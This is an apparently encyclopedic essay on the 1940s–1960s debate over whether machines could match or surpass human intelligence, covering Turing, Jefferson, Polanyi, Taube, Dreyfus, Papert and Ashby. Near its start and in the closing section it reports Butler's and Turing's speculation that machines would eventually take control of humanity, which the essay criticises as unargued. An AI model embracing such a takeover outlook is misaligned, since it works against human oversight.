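# The claim that machines can never match human intelligence, and the early argument that human limits do not bind machines

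## The first computers and the question they raised

In the 1940s, engineers in Britain and the United States built the first electronic computers, and people began to argue over whether a machine could ever be as intelligent as a person. Most educated people assumed it could not. The English mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out much of the theory behind the new machines, wrote at the start of a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, that people usually assumed this "without argument". Copeland (2004) reprints the report in *The Essential Turing* and calls it in effect the first manifesto of artificial intelligence. Turing had a few allies, including the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby and the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. They replied that human intelligence also has limits, and that nothing known would restrict a machine to the same ones.

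### Machines with the memory of a minnow

Before the war a "computer" was a person. *The Modern History of Computing*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes many thousands of clerks who worked through calculations by fixed rules for businesses, governments and research establishments. A clerk might have a desk calculator, such as the popular Brunsviga. These machines were about the size of a typewriter and could add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers (Lavington, *Early British Computers*, 1980), but the clerk had to decide what to do next.

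Electronics made it possible to hand over that part as well. From February 1944 the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime cryptographic centre, ran a machine called Colossus, whose first version contained about 1,600 vacuum tubes. In 1945 a team at the University of Pennsylvania completed the larger ENIAC, which the US Army wanted for calculating artillery tables. Both machines were fast but laborious to set up, because an operator had to move plugs and reset switches for each new calculation. The British government kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so the public debate went on as if ENIAC had come first. Good had worked on the same codebreaking problem as Colossus, and Turing knew the engineering behind it. Neither could mention this work, though it probably contributed to their confidence.

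The next machines stored their instructions in memory. At Manchester University, the engineers F. C. Williams and Tom Kilburn ran a program of seventeen instructions on a small test machine, the "Baby", on 21 June 1948. Cambridge's EDSAC followed in 1949. In May 1950 the National Physical Laboratory in London ran a pilot version of Turing's design, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), which was for some time the fastest computer in the world. In 1946 the laboratory's director had thought it very possible that one machine would meet the needs of the whole country, but by 1951 computers were being sold commercially, with the Ferranti Mark I in Britain and the UNIVAC in the United States. By the summer of 1952 the Ferranti at Manchester could play a complete game of draughts at a reasonable speed and solve mate-in-two chess problems by trying every move.

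A table in Turing's 1948 report shows most clearly how small these machines were. He measured a machine's memory capacity in binary digits (bits), as the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the machine can be in. A wheel that clicks between three positions has a capacity of about 1.6 bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of states.

| Machine | Memory in binary digits |
| --- | --- |
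| Brunsviga desk calculator | 90 |
| ENIAC, without punched cards and with a fixed program | 600 |
| Manchester machine, as working on 8 July 1948 | 1,100 |
| ACE, as proposed | 60,000 |

At eight digits to a letter, the Manchester machine could hold a line or two of print. The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook gives 1,024 digits for the store on its cathode-ray tube, so Turing's rougher figure is about right. The planned ACE could have held a few pages. Turing's estimates for the ACE varied. In a lecture in February 1947, he had put its main store at about 200,000 digits, in 200 tubes of mercury, and guessed that this was comparable with the memory of a minnow.

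Turing thought memory, more than speed, decided how complicated a machine's behaviour could be. He told an audience in 1947 that computers would need much larger stores than any yet available before they could show genuine intelligence, and he never claimed that the machines of his day were intelligent. By 1950 the Manchester computer had a magnetic drum and a capacity of about 165,000 digits, some 150 times what it had two years earlier. That year he guessed that a program able to carry on a conversation would need about a billion digits, roughly six thousand times the Manchester computer's capacity.

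### One machine for every job

The most important change for the argument was in how people gave a computer its task. A stored-program computer holds its instructions in the same memory as its data. ETHW's *Manchester University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives, 1948-1951* quotes Max Newman, the mathematician who started the Manchester project, calling the Baby the first automatic general-purpose computing machine "to have actually worked".

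In 1950 Turing gave an invented example of how a number can serve as an instruction. The machine's memory consists of numbered positions, each holding ten decimal digits, and one instruction is 6809430217. The last two digits, 17, stand for an operation, here addition, and the other eight give two addresses. The machine adds the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and stores the result in 4302. It normally carries out its instructions in order, but an instruction can make it jump to the one in position 6707 if position 4505 contains a zero. Jumps allow a short list of instructions to run thousands of times, and they allow the machine's next step to depend on the results it has just produced.

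An operator gives such a machine a new job by putting different numbers into its memory, without rewiring it. Because instructions are also numbers, a program can calculate a new instruction and then execute it. Turing suggested in the 1947 lecture that a machine might learn from experience this way.

The stored-program computer grew out of pure mathematics that Turing published in 1936, before there were any electronic computers. He imagined a machine with an endless tape divided into squares and a scanner that reads one square at a time. At each step the scanner can erase or print a symbol, move one square along, and change its internal state, all according to a fixed table. A table with four states is enough to print 0 1 0 1 forever, leaving a blank square after each digit. Turing then showed that one special table, the universal machine, can imitate any other. Its tape holds a description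 of the machine to be imitated, and at every step it reads the description to find what that machine would do. The universal machine never has to change, however complicated the other machine is, because the description on the tape contains all the complication.

By 1948, Turing reported, logicians agreed that such machines could carry out anything one could properly call "rule of thumb" or "purely mechanical". A practical computer is a universal machine with a finite tape, and it can carry out all such procedures only if it has enough memory and time. Turing tried to show that the ACE would be truly universal if its memory could grow without end, but said he had proved no formal theorem, because every way he arranged the extra memory left some number of unlimited size to store. He also calculated that if light has to travel at least a centimetre between steps, and nobody will wait more than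 a hundred years for an answer, a calculation can have at most about 10^20 steps.

The universal machine changed what people had to argue about. One can find out what a mechanical calculator such as the Brunsviga can do by examining its gears. A universal machine's hardware rules out almost nothing unless it is too small or too slow, so the question becomes what any program could do. Turing put the question in nearly those terms in his 1950 paper. He asked whether a particular digital computer, given adequate storage and speed, could be programmed to pass for a person in conversation.

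*The Mechanical Mind in History* (Husbands, Holland and Wheeler, 2008) describes how René Descartes argued in 1637 that mechanisms could account for a good deal of behaviour but not for reason. On this account, he thought of a machine as a collection of special-purpose devices, and held that no single machine could contain the enormous number it would need to act as people do. This was sensible given that his examples were clocks and growling automata. After 1936 the number of devices was no longer the difficulty, since one universal machine could do the work of many if it had the right program. In 1948, however, nobody knew how to write a program that would make a machine act as people do.

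Universality covers only what can be reduced to rules, so those who doubt that machines can match human intelligence can still deny that human thinking can be reduced to rules. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges explains in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* that if what the brain does is computable, a computer can imitate it. Much of the later dispute, especially about mathematical proof, is over whether what the brain does is computable.

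### Claims that the debate ran together

People who said that machines could not think meant several different things, often at once. Some meant "not yet", and Turing agreed with them. In 1950 he wrote that he was not asking whether the computers then available would do well at conversation, only whether there were "imaginable computers" that would. Others meant "never", which is a claim about every program anyone could write, and ENIAC's limitations do not support it. A single working program would refute the claim that machines can never do a particular task, while no number of failures would prove it. But the lack of a known obstacle doesn't show that such a program exists either, and a cautious person in 1948 could fairly have said that there was no real evidence on the question.

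The claim that a machine could match human intelligence is also separate from the claim that it could exceed it. Machines had already surpassed people in single skills without matching them in general. Turing noted that a man who tried to pass himself off as the computer would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. People disputed whether a machine could match or surpass human beings across the whole range of thought, and an argument that it could match them may not show that it could surpass them. In 1948 Turing gave a great positive reason for believing in thinking machines, which was that engineers could imitate any small part of a man, as the microphone does the ear. If this argument is accepted completely, it leads to a mechanical man, but gives no reason yet to think he would be cleverer than the original. To show that he would be, one also needs to explain why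 human limits would not carry over to the machine.

The most damaging confusion was between behaving intelligently and being conscious. One can believe that a machine might some day write, reason and converse as well as anyone, and still deny that it would feel or understand anything. Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester brain surgeon, argued against thinking machines in a 1949 lecture, *The Mind of Mechanical Man*, and objections like his treat inner experience as what matters. In 1950 Turing proposed judging a machine by whether an interrogator conversing in text can tell it from a person, a method now called the Turing test. The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook observes that this let him avoid saying what consciousness is. Critics could reply that he had changed the subject, and in a sense he had, since he openly replaced one question with another. Because the two questions differ, no demonstration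 of what a machine can do will refute someone who claims that machines will never have experiences, and arguments about experience don't show whether a machine could outdo its makers at mathematics or war.

### From Butler to Good

The idea that machines might surpass people is much older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, who later became well known as a novelist. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to people as animals are shaped by natural selection. His example was the pocket watch, which had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He argued that people were giving machines more self-regulating power every day, and that this power would be to machines what intellect had been to humanity. "We are ourselves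 creating our own successors", he wrote. In time, he thought, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would on the whole be treated kindly. He admitted that machines were still held back by their dependence on people to reproduce, but thought human interest was working to remove that limit. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

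It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant the letter, which is partly a joke and argues from a trend without explaining how a machine would come to think. But in his *Preface to the Revised Edition* (1901), he recalled enlarging it for a London paper in 1865 and again for *Erewhon*, the satirical novel he published in March 1872, about a country whose people have got rid of their machines for fear of being overtaken. Turing cited the book in 1951, when he considered what would follow if thinking machines arrived.

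In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She thought it might compose music, but denied that it could originate anything. Butler's letter appeared in 1863 and *Erewhon* in 1872. Turing described the universal machine in 1936, and Colossus and ENIAC followed in 1944 and 1945. In November 1946 the *Surrey Comet*, a suburban newspaper quoted by The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, wrote about "Britain's new electronic brain", and headline writers on both sides of the Atlantic used "giant brains" freely for the rest of the decade. Turing's 1947 London lecture is the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. In 1948 the Baby ran, Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, and Wiener published *Cybernetics*. Jefferson lectured in 1949, and that October Manchester University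 held a long, rambling discussion on the mind and the computing machine. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* appeared in 1950, and he presented the argument on BBC radio in 1951 and 1952. Ashby published a design for an "intelligence-amplifier" in 1956. In 1961 J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to argue that machines could not match the human mind. In 1965 Good published his paper on the first ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person.

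Among Turing's allies, Wiener was the American who named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and he discussed its ideas with Turing in London in the spring of 1947. Ashby, an English psychiatrist, wanted to know how a designer could build something more capable than himself. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, continued to defend Turing's views after Turing died in 1954. Among Turing's opponents, Jefferson argued from his knowledge of the brain and Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, argued from logic. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, joined the Manchester discussions and argued with Turing in person.

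## The case that no machine could equal the human mind

Those who denied that a machine could equal the human mind shared no single argument. Some repeated Lovelace's objection, which the physicist Douglas Hartree discussed in 1949, and Lucas relied on Gödel's theorem. Turing suspected that pride and fear explained much of the remaining opposition. Other critics based their arguments on feeling, practical skill, the meaning of words or the human body, and these arguments differ widely in how much they would rule out if sound.

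### A sonnet written from feeling

Jefferson, the Manchester brain surgeon, gave the argument from feeling its best-known form in his Lister Oration, *The Mind of Mechanical Man*, which the British Medical Journal printed in 1949. In a 1960 postscript, he noted that it was the first paper by a neurologist faced with the new electronic machines. Turing (1950) quoted its central passage in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Jefferson would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by throwing symbols together at random, and know that it had written it. He denied that any mechanism could do this. He thought a machine could easily signal an emotion artificially, but could not feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, or be warmed by flattery or charmed by sex.

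Jefferson argues that a brain writes from feeling and no mechanism feels, so no mechanism equals a brain. His claim covers every mechanism anyone could ever build, not only those of 1949. It is about inner experience, although the sonnet makes it look like a claim about performance. A machine could write as well as Shakespeare and still fail, because Jefferson required the words to come from feeling. In the passage Turing quoted, Jefferson gives no reason for thinking that no mechanism feels. Anyone who thinks the brain is itself a mechanism will reject that premise, because brains feel.

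Turing answered that nobody applies Jefferson's standard to other people. If feeling is what counts, the only way to be sure that a machine or a person thinks is to be that machine or person. This leads to solipsism, the view that one can be certain of no mind but one's own. Turing allowed that this might be the most logical view, but it makes conversation difficult, and people normally avoid the problem by a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

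He then compared his test to an oral examination, which teachers already use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learned it by rote. He imagined an examiner questioning a machine that has written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Mr. Pickwick and Christmas, which is also a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up an "easy contrivance", which Turing took to mean something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on.

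The reply works against anyone who demands certainty, but it proves less than Turing wanted. We have more evidence than behaviour when we judge whether a neighbour has feelings, because the neighbour has the same kind of body and brain as we do and grew up in the same way. We can therefore doubt that a machine has feelings without doubting that the neighbour does. *Can Machines Think*, an article in the journal Philosophy that cites Jefferson, makes a similar point with an example from Locke and Descartes. We would hesitate to say that a parrot that talked and argued like a man had conscious thoughts, yet we readily credit a person of very low intelligence with some sort of mental life, so conversation can't be the only evidence we use.

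Turing wrote that there was some mystery about consciousness, but that nobody had to solve it before deciding whether a machine could do well in his test. That seems right, but it leaves Jefferson's claim about feeling neither proved nor refuted. People still make that claim. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a recent article, holds that AI systems "do not think; they compute".

Turing also noticed that many narrower objections turn into this one when challenged. People told him that a machine would never be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. If someone then described how a machine could do one of these things, the critic was seldom impressed, because the method had to be mechanical and so seemed "really rather base". It is therefore worth asking such critics beforehand whether any performance would change their minds, because if none would,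 the argument is about experience.

### Skill that nobody can write down

Michael Polanyi's objection began with the claim that people know more than they can tell. His standard example, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and the resulting curve pushes him upright. For a given angle of tilt, the sharpness of the curve has to vary inversely with the square of his speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a learner who memorised it would still fall off. Polanyi thought much of science and medicine was similar, since a doctor learns to recognise a disease by seeing cases and could not write down everything he notices.

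The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who became the best-known critic of artificial intelligence, took up this line of thought. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) credits Frederick Crosson with being the first to see its relevance to computers. Crosson reasoned that people often rely on clues to which they are not explicitly attending, whereas every step of a digital computer has to be definite enough for a yes or a no. He concluded that the human activity differed fundamentally from the program that simulates it. Dreyfus pointed out that Crosson had not made clear whether someone could in principle make all the unnoticed clues explicit, or what would be lost by doing so.

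If a skilled person can't state what he knows, a programmer who works by interviewing him will fail. Turing described this method in 1950, writing that to make a machine imitate a person at some complex operation, "one has to ask him how it is done" and then turn the answer into instructions. Polanyi's point is a serious objection to this method, but it doesn't rule out others. A program for riding a bicycle doesn't have to contain what the cyclist knows. It only needs some procedure that keeps the bicycle up, and an engineer might get one from physics or by letting the machine practise. The argument also concerns only performance, and has no bearing on whether the machine would experience the ride.

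Turing replied to a similar but cruder view, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. He named nobody who held it. It starts from the fact that no set of rules tells a person what to do in every situation. A driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but a fault may make both appear together. He may decide that stopping is safest, and then find that it has caused some further difficulty. Turing agreed with all of this but objected to the inference people drew from it, which he reconstructed roughly as follows: if each man had a definite set of rules by which he ran his life, he would be no better than a machine; there are no such rules; so men cannot be machines.

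The inference fails because, even if having a rulebook would make a man a machine, a man without one may still be a machine of some other kind. Turing thought people missed this because they confused "rules of conduct" with "laws of behaviour". By rules of conduct he meant precepts that a person can be aware of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. By laws of behaviour he meant laws of nature that apply to a man's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Putting laws of behaviour into the argument improves its logic, because Turing accepted that anything governed by such laws is some sort of machine and that any machine is governed by them. But the critic then has to show that no such laws exist. Only scientific observation could find them, and a scientist could never say that he had searched enough.

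Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for a number they had not yet tried. The machine followed exact laws, yet someone who only watched it might never discover them. Failure to find the laws of human behaviour is therefore poor evidence that there are none.

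This refutes the argument Turing set out, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to build the machine. His small program shows how hard it can be to work out a system's laws by watching it, and human behaviour is a far harder case. A follower of Polanyi could accept all of Turing's reply and still say that nobody knew how to program a skill.

### Taube on translation and chess

Mortimer Taube, a librarian with a doctorate in philosophy from Berkeley, invented a well-known indexing system. In 1961 he published *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines*, when researchers were promising that computers would soon translate languages and learn to play good chess. He thought computers could do neither, because both tasks required people to reduce meaning or learning to formal rules, which he believed was impossible.

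Jahoda's (1962) review *Machine Translation*, in College & Research Libraries, summarises Taube's argument that machines could not translate languages. For a machine to translate, someone must first break each language into formal elements, which the machine can handle by shape alone, without regard to meaning. Each element in the first language must then correspond to exactly one element in the second. Taube denied that either condition holds. By implication, machines could not do abstracting or indexing either.

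The requirement of one-to-one correspondence seems mistaken. A program can keep several possible translations of a word and choose between them by looking at the rest of the sentence, which is roughly what a human translator does. Taube would have had a stronger argument if he had asked how the program is to choose. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation himself, gave the example of a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers see at once that this pen is a playpen because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are, which they can't learn from the grammar. Bar-Hillel thought that people settle such cases by drawing on a huge store of facts about the world, and no translation program of the time had one. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that it saw no immediate or predictable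 prospect of useful machine translation. That was a fair verdict on programs built from dictionaries and grammars, but it has no bearing on a program that somehow acquired the facts.

Taube's argument about learning was similar. He distinguished between learning the rules of chess, which anyone can write down, and learning to play chess. He estimated that formalising a forty-move game would take 10^120 instructions. No computer could ever carry out that many; in 1948 Turing had estimated that a calculation could have at most about 10^20 steps. But Taube's number applies only to a machine that works through every possible game, which human players do not do and nobody was seriously proposing for machines. Dreyfus quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1950 had already proposed a program that would look only at the important continuations, such as captures and main threats, and follow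 each far enough to see where it led.

Taube was more convincing when he attacked particular claims. *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (Bardi, 2024) describes his treatment of the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon that was meant to solve many kinds of problems by a single method. The program compared its current state with its goal, picked out a difference and looked for an operation that would reduce it. Its designers illustrated the method with a parent who has to get his son to nursery school. He needs a car to cover the distance, but the car needs a new battery, so he must reach a repair shop, and for that he needs a telephone. Taube objected that such rules worked in controlled settings and had little to do with the way people solve problems in context. By 1972 Dreyfus had reported that the program's designers had abandoned it.

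Taube also complained that AI researchers accepted explanations just because nothing forbade their being true. Science that did this, he wrote, became "indistinguishable from superstition". This was a reasonable complaint about researchers who announced thinking machines before they had built any. But it doesn't settle whether a machine could equal the human mind, since a claim without evidence may still be true, and Taube had no proof of the opposite. He said that no machine ever could, but his arguments, which like Polanyi's concern performance, supported only the narrower claim that a machine could not do so by the rules he considered.

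Jahoda did not try to refute Taube in detail. He found the book interesting and often amusing, but its tone made him somewhat doubtful that Taube was detached enough to be a critic. Taube had half admitted this in his introduction, where he apologised for some devious passages by saying that if the fox twists and turns, so must the hound. Jahoda added that, on an unsophisticated level, the book would reassure librarians that computers would not take their jobs. More recently, Garvey has argued that AI researchers and their critics can both learn a good deal from Taube.

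### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

Dreyfus made the most developed case. He taught philosophy at MIT, where one of the leading AI groups worked, and first published his criticisms in 1965 in a paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. The title came from a comparison he repeated in his 1972 book. Alchemists had been so successful at distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt that, after several hundred years of failing to turn lead into gold, they still refused to believe their methods could not do it. He thought AI researchers had made the same mistake when early success with logic puzzles convinced them that the rest of intelligence was the same kind of problem.

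Dreyfus thought they could believe this only because of assumptions they had never examined. They assumed that neurons work like on-off switches, that the mind applies rules to bits of information, that whatever a person understands can be put into logical form, and that the world consists of facts independent of one another. He thought the biological evidence was already against the first assumption, since nerve cells seemed to carry information in the rate and timing of their pulses, like an analogue device, which works with continuous quantities.

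Turing had answered this objection in 1950. He agreed that the nervous system is not a digital machine, and used the differential analyser, an analogue calculator, as an example. If asked for the value of pi, it would give a slightly inaccurate answer. A digital computer could not predict that exact answer, but it could choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer can simulate an analogue one if a precise mathematical function describes what the analogue machine does. The biology therefore does little to support his case, which depends on the other assumptions.

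His main argument was about relevance. Suppose a program has to make sense of a scene with a knife in it. The knife's meaning depends on whether the setting is a kitchen, an operating theatre or a fight. To recognise a kitchen, the program must pick out the features that matter. But which features matter depends on a still wider context, which the program also has to recognise by a rule, and so on without end. The programmer could stop the regress by supplying a fixed list of contexts, based on his own sense of what is usually important. But almost any fact may become important in some situation, so he would have to spell out everything he takes for granted as a human being.

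Dreyfus thought people avoid the regress because they are always in a situation. They carry over their sense of what is going on from the moment before, and things stand out for them because they have bodies to move and needs to satisfy. He did not think these needs were a list of goals that a programmer could copy. A man who falls in love needs one particular woman, but he did not need her in particular before he met her, and he discovers what he needed by finding it. Dreyfus concluded that no digital machine could simulate this, because such a machine passes only through a series of determinate states.

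He sorted intelligent activities into four areas according to how much of this human background they require.

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | His verdict for digital computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Word-by-word dictionary lookup, trial and error in a maze | Programmable |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, proofs by a mechanical procedure | Programmable |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs with no mechanical procedure | Partly programmable |
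| Nonformal | Riddles, translating a natural language, recognising varied or distorted patterns | Out of reach |

Researchers went wrong, he argued, when they took success in the simple formal area as a first step towards the nonformal one.

Dreyfus was mostly right about the particular programs that much of the book discusses. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Neither had happened. Programs that could handle a few facts stopped working well as more were added, and methods that worked for one problem seldom worked for another. These criticisms applied to programs for which people had written the facts and search rules by hand, so they are evidence against that method rather than against machine intelligence in general.

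Dreyfus meant the regress of contexts and the argument from needs to go further, and to show that nobody could program a digital computer of any size with adult intelligence. He did not mean them to hold for all machines. He saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an intelligent artificial body from parts sufficiently like a human being's, and he suggested that research should aim in the long run at machines that were not digital. He doubted that a computer could start like a child and learn its way to intelligence, because the psychologist Jean Piaget's work suggested that learning draws on the same abilities as mature intelligence, but he left the possibility open. So although Dreyfus is the critic best known for saying "never", he said it only of digital computers, and mainly of attempts to program intelligence into them ready-made. His claim was also about performance,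 since he accepted Turing's test as a suitable goal for researchers and standard for their critics.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician in the MIT group, answered Dreyfus's early papers in a long and very rude memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He says that Dreyfus's conclusions are those of a taxi driver or of Papert's maiden Aunt Agatha, whose reasons are at least honest. The memo also contains several good arguments.

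Papert first separated three claims that Dreyfus tended to conflate: that machines are limited in principle, that research had stagnated, and that the limit lay not far beyond what programs had already achieved. The first claim is of little interest unless one can say where the limit is, since some limits, such as being unable to draw a round square, apply to humans too. Dreyfus's evidence for a nearby limit came mostly from the supposed stagnation, which Papert thought he had also misread, because a maturing field looks stagnant to an outsider who counts only finished products. Pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers of a supersonic airliner each work on a specialised problem and could not build an aeroplane alone.

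Papert also objected that Dreyfus treated a program's failure as evidence that the task was impossible. Dreyfus worried, for example, about how long a computer would take to find an item in a long list, and wrote as if it had to check the items one by one, although programmers already knew much faster methods. Dreyfus also didn't consider whether a task that defeated the computers of the 1950s would defeat one with a thousand or a million times their capacity. According to Papert, Dreyfus's theory allowed "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". This seems to be Papert's most damaging criticism, because it applies to nearly every argument based on the failures of early machines, including Taube's.

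The deepest disagreement was over introspection. Dreyfus relied on careful descriptions of the experience of playing chess or recognising a face, which doesn't feel like following rules. Papert replied that being human does not feel like what we imagine being a computer to be, but that an engineer can learn nothing from this. When he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign of the separate cells in his retina. Even if experience did reveal how people do a thing, a machine might do it differently. He made a similar point about determinate states. The letter *x* in an equation is a definite symbol, yet it can stand for a number that nobody has fixed. A program made of definite steps can handle what is vague or undecided in the same way, and Dreyfus has no good answer to this in his argument from needs.

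Papert carefully distinguished performance from inner experience, and wrote that he would say nothing about whether computers experience indeterminacy. He was less careful about Dreyfus's words. He emphasized that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while his paper was in press. Dreyfus replied, in a note to the 1972 book, that he had never said no computer would play amateur chess. He had reported that none yet did, which was true in 1965.

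Dreyfus turned out to be closer to right about the state of research than Papert, who had declared that there was no stagnation. Dreyfus (1992) recounts in *What Computers Still Can't Do* how attempts to program an understanding of children's stories failed because the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old and nobody knew how to write it down. Marvin Minsky, who led the MIT group, had predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation, but in 1982 he told a reporter that it was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

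By 1992 Dreyfus had narrowed his claim. He wrote that the failure of programs built from facts and rules did not show that such programs were impossible, and that nobody had proved that they were. He also welcomed neural networks, systems of many simple connected units that adjust the strengths of their connections in response to examples. Their designer gives them past situations and responses instead of rules, and hopes that they will respond sensibly to new situations. This fitted his view of human skill, in which a beginner at chess follows rules but a grandmaster sees what to do. He compared the idea that the grandmaster must still be using the rules unconsciously to the idea that a cyclist rides on invisible training wheels.

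A simulated network, however, runs on an ordinary digital computer, which passes through determinate states just as the General Problem Solver did. Dreyfus had thought that digital computers could only partly master chess and Go, and that translation was beyond them. Computers have since beaten the best human players at both games, and language models that learned from examples translate everyday prose. His criticism of programming intelligence by hand has held up much better than his claim about the limits of digital computers.

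## The case that human limits do not bind machines

Even if Jefferson, Polanyi and Dreyfus were all wrong, a machine that exactly matched human intelligence would still have human limits, such as forgetting telephone numbers and making slips in long division. Turing argued on the radio in 1951 that a machine could think better than a person, and Ashby gave another argument for this in 1956. Neither man set out his argument step by step, and each assumed something that the other tried to support.

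### Turing's heretical theory

Turing gave his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC programme made in Manchester on which a panel discussed each week's talk. Newman and Polanyi were regular members of the panel. Turing began with the slogan "You cannot make a machine to think for you", which he said people usually accepted without question, and said he would question it.

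Turing thought the slogan owed much of its appeal to commercial machinery, which does one specific job over and over. Logicians had less reason to believe it, because they knew that a machine could in theory check any proof in *Principia Mathematica*, the system in which Whitehead and Russell derived mathematics from logic. After a brief reply to Gödel's theorem, he claimed that people could build machines that would simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely. Such machines would sometimes make mistakes and sometimes say something new and interesting. He admitted that he could not state this claim exactly. It would not be enough for a machine to produce every true statement sooner or later, because a machine that printed all possible statements would do that, and nobody could rely on its output.

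The memory of the machine Turing then sketched would list, in order, every remark it had made or received and every move it had played at chess, Go or bridge. Indexes would let it look up what it had done in similar situations and how things had turned out. At first it might simply do whatever had worked most often before. A schoolmaster would teach it, using one key for pleasure and another for pain. He would know nothing about its inner workings, because if he did, he could arrange the lessons to build in the answers, which Turing thought "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". A mechanic who suspected a fault could return the machine to an earlier state and ask for the lessons again.

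Turing also wanted the machine to make some of its choices using a tape of random digits. An experimenter could then fix ten of these choices, for example, to see whether the machine developed better. If it did, about one machine in 1,024 would make the same ten choices by chance and develop at least as well. Nobody can return a child to an earlier state, or raise a thousand copies of him and keep the best. Turing did not point this out, but it is one of the better reasons in the talk to expect a machine to overtake its teacher.

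At the end, Turing assumed for the sake of argument that such machines were possible and considered the consequences. He expected great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but thought they would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, he thought, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

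Turing's point about death is a good one. A mathematician spends some twenty years learning what his predecessors knew and has a few decades to add to it, and then his successors have to learn it all again. The point about conversation is weaker, because people talk to one another too, and they have libraries. A fair comparison would be between a society of machines and a society of people, and Turing would have had to explain why the machines would learn more from each other than people do. He also gave no reason why machines that thought better than people would take control. That depends on what the machines would try to do and what people would let them do, and he discussed neither.

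In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing argued from universality that a computer with enough storage and speed could behave like a brain, provided that calculation can in principle predict what a brain does. He conceded that people could reasonably challenge this condition. The physicist Arthur Eddington, for example, had argued that quantum mechanics made such prediction impossible even in theory. Turing guessed that the computer would need at least a hundred times the storage of the one at Manchester. He considered the program a bigger problem, and compared writing it to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, without enough paper and without knowing what to write.

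Because of universality, Turing said, a more complicated brain would need more storage and a longer program, but not a more complicated computer. Nothing in this reasoning makes the human brain an upper limit. Speakers on the subject usually comforted their listeners by naming something human that no machine could ever imitate. Turing declined to do so because he believed that "no such bounds can be set".

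In his 1950 paper, while discussing Gödel's theorem, Turing had already allowed that some people might be cleverer than any given machine, but added that there might be "other machines cleverer again, and so on". If there were always a person cleverer than each new machine, neither side would stay ahead. Machines would come out ahead only if some machine were cleverer than every person, and in that passage Turing gave no reason to think this would happen.

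### Ashby's graph and Watt's engine

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, did give a reason. He worried that people had "built a civilization beyond our understanding" and that its social and economic problems were getting out of hand. He thought the natural response of looking for a Napoleon or an Archimedes could achieve little, citing a graph of adult intelligence quotients (IQs) based on the work of the psychologist David Wechsler. He wrote that the important feature was the emptiness on the right of the graph, since few people score above 150 and nobody above 200. He concluded that man's intellectual powers are "as bounded as are those of his muscles".

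Ashby compared this with the position of the Romans, whose engineering sometimes required great physical strength. Very strong slaves were useful, and he supposed that the Romans sometimes thought of breeding stronger ones. But the real advance came when people stopped relying on their own bodies and, with James Watt's steam engine, used power already present in nature. A modern workman might control a thousand horsepower, although his own muscles supply only about a tenth of one. An "intelligence-amplifier" with the same ratio, ten thousand to one, would give an ordinary person an IQ of a million. Ashby proposed that the designer make a small choice that would set off a much larger process of selection, and he thought that builders of average ability could do this.

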